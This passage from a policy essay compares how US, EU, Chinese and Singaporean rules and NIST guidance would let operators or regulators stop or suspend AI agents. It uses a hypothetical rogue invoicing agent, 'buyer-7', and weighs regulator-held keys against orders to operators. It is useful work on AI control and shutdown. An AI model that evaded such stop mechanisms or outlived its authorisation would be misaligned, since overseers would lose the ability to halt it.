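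The United States had no federal law on AI identity when Otsuka and colleagues surveyed five jurisdictions in April 2026. Two Senate bills from September 2025 deal with AI developers and their products, but neither would create a power to suspend an agent's identity. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over harmful AI products and require foreign developers to name someone in the US who can receive legal papers. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

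California came closer to a stop rule with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control. Here too, the developer would have operated the shutdown mechanism. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who would stop the agent | What the power reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU stop function | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The people overseeing it | The product |
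| EU orders to restrict, withdraw or recall | Apply now | The company responsible, or the authority if it fails to act | The product, through the companies behind it |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Apply now | The company, on a regulator's order | The operator and its service |
| China's agent guidelines | Policy, with recalls planned in sensitive sectors | The company, under a regulator's supervision | The product |
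| China's agent identity standards | Recommended | Whoever manages the identity | The identity |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | The operator | The running agent |
| The two US Senate bills | Not law | Nobody, directly | The developer and its product |

### What official guidance leaves open

NIST can't suspend anybody's agent, but companies and other standards bodies often follow its guidance. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to manage agents' keys, including "Issuance, update, and revocation". They didn't ask about recovery after a loss, or who may take over an agent against its operator's wishes. They suggested that SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across different systems, could help revoke an agent's identity in all of them. The planned project postpones work on outside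 agents, so it wouldn't yet help the businesses receiving buyer-7's invoices.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it now takes feedback continuously. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI". Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies including Okta and Cloudflare, responding to a separate NIST consultation on agent security, called for agents to have their own credentials and for revocation at machine speed.

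*Back to the Future*, a later post by NIST staff, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. This is harder for consumers' agents, because people often give an agent their own password, and a website may then be unable to tell the agent from its owner. In that case, nobody could suspend the agent's access without also locking its owner out. NIST plans more publications, but it hasn't yet given detailed instructions for recovering or suspending an agent.

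The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which Bengio and colleagues wrote after an international meeting in May, covers intervention in more detail. It had over 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents recommends traceable identity. Each agent would have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that are limited in time and scope and that it can't pass on. This would let other parties check who they are dealing with, let investigators trace an action to an agent, and help people intervene when something goes wrong.

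Bengio and colleagues also ask organisations to decide whether an agent's credentials should expire, pass to someone else or need new authorisation when the agent outlives the user session that authorised it. They don't choose between these options. Suppose the employee who connected buyer-7 to the company's email leaves. If the credentials expire at once, buyer-7 may miss a supplier's warning. If they pass to a colleague automatically, that person becomes responsible for access they never approved. Requiring new authorisation seems best, with a few days in which buyer-7 can read mail but not send it.

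To stop an agent, they recommend controls outside the agent's own reasoning, ranging from slowing it down to shutting it off completely. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the operator, the platform or both, is also responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. They don't propose giving a regulator the agent's keys.

### Article 45 and the power to decide whom to trust

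A government that can decide which key everyone else accepts as an agent's doesn't need the agent's original key. The EU has already debated this issue for websites. A browser trusts a list of certificate authorities, organisations that confirm which public key belongs to which website. Anyone who controls a trusted authority can issue a false certificate for any site and, if they can also intercept a user's connection, read the traffic.

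In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google. Somebody used it to spy on about 300,000 internet users, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of learning about the certificate. In 2019, Kazakhstan's government told people to install its own certificate and used it to intercept traffic to sites such as Facebook. Browser makers blocked that certificate too.

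Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, in its 2024 version, requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities that member states have approved, so that people can see which company or person is behind a website. An earlier draft would also have stopped browser makers from imposing security requirements beyond the EU's own standards. In November 2023, hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against that draft. They warned that any member state could approve an authority that helped it spy on people throughout the EU, and that browser makers couldn't remove that authority without the government's permission.

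The final law has two safeguards. Its introductory text leaves browser makers free to choose how they encrypt traffic and check a website's address, so they can use a state-approved certificate to display the owner's name without relying on it to secure the connection. Article 45a also lets them take precautions against a certificate if they have well-founded security concerns. They must report this to the Commission and the national supervisor, and the supervisor investigates. If the supervisor leaves the certificate's approval in place, it asks the browser maker to lift the precautions.

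These are gains, but the freedom over encryption appears in an introductory recital, which carries less legal weight than an article. The supervisor also belongs to the country that approved the certificate authority, so it could have to judge misuse by its own government.

A compulsory agent register could create the same danger. If the law required suppliers to accept whatever key a state register listed for buyer-7, an official could list a different key and place orders as buyer-7 that suppliers would have to accept. Suppliers should therefore be free to refuse a key when they have evidence against it. The register could certify who operates buyer-7, while the operator's own log would remain the proof of its key. The register should also publish every change, so that the bicycle maker can see a false entry.

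### An order to the operator or a key for the regulator

A regulator could order the bicycle maker to stop buyer-7, or use a key to suspend the agent directly. The Clipper chip's record is a good reason not to give the regulator a rotation key too.

The key is faster than an order. If the company takes the full 15 working days that the AI Act allows, buyer-7 can send about 504,000 fake invoices in those three weeks, at 1,000 an hour. But a regulator with a key still has to receive complaints, check them and decide, and in the Drift case detection took much longer than revocation. An urgent order can also be fast. A 2021 EU law on terrorist content requires online hosts to remove material within one hour of receiving an order. Hosts have to provide a contact point for these orders, and those based outside the EU have to appoint a legal representative inside it. Agent platforms could have the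 same duties.

Orders are weaker across borders because an operator abroad may ignore them. A key would work wherever the agent runs, but other governments would want one too. If 30 governments each had a key, any of them could silence a journalist's agent anywhere in the world. When an operator won't cooperate, a regulator can order banks, platforms and phone companies in its own country to refuse the agent. This is like a local block by a supplier, but it covers a whole country. The agent keeps working elsewhere, which is essential for the journalist but also lets a swindler's agent continue abroad.

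An order also gives the operator something to challenge. Under EU product safety rules, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, though the authority can skip this in an emergency. The EU law on terrorist content lets the authorities in a host's home country review another country's order within 72 hours. If a regulator uses its own key instead, the agent stops without an order, and the operator may spend a day looking for a software fault before learning that the regulator stopped it. A law could require the regulator to give notice and reasons, but the operator would depend on the regulator to comply.

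If one key could suspend all two million agents on a register, a thief who stole it could stop every one of them, which is far more damage than one forged order could do. Forged orders are also a problem. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to hackers who posed as police officers with emergency requests. A platform should therefore confirm each order through a contact it already has. If it suspends the agent before checking, the operator loses only a few hours to a forged order, whereas leaked data can't be recovered.

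Orders therefore seem the better choice for nearly all agents, with a one-hour deadline in emergencies and a quick review afterwards. The regulator should send them to the operator first, and to the platform if the operator doesn't respond. Each order should name the agent's identifier as well as its software, so that the operator can't restart the agent on another system under the same name.

An order needs someone to receive it, which is a problem for agents whose keys no person holds. The US Treasury had a similar problem in 2022, when it imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Nobody could change or remove the program's core code. In November 2024, an appeals court ruled that this code wasn't anyone's property, so the Treasury couldn't use its powers over foreign property to block it. If no person holds an agent's keys, a regulator could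 still give orders to its host, its model provider and the exchanges that convert its money. It would be easier to require anyone who launches an agent to name a person or company that can stop it.
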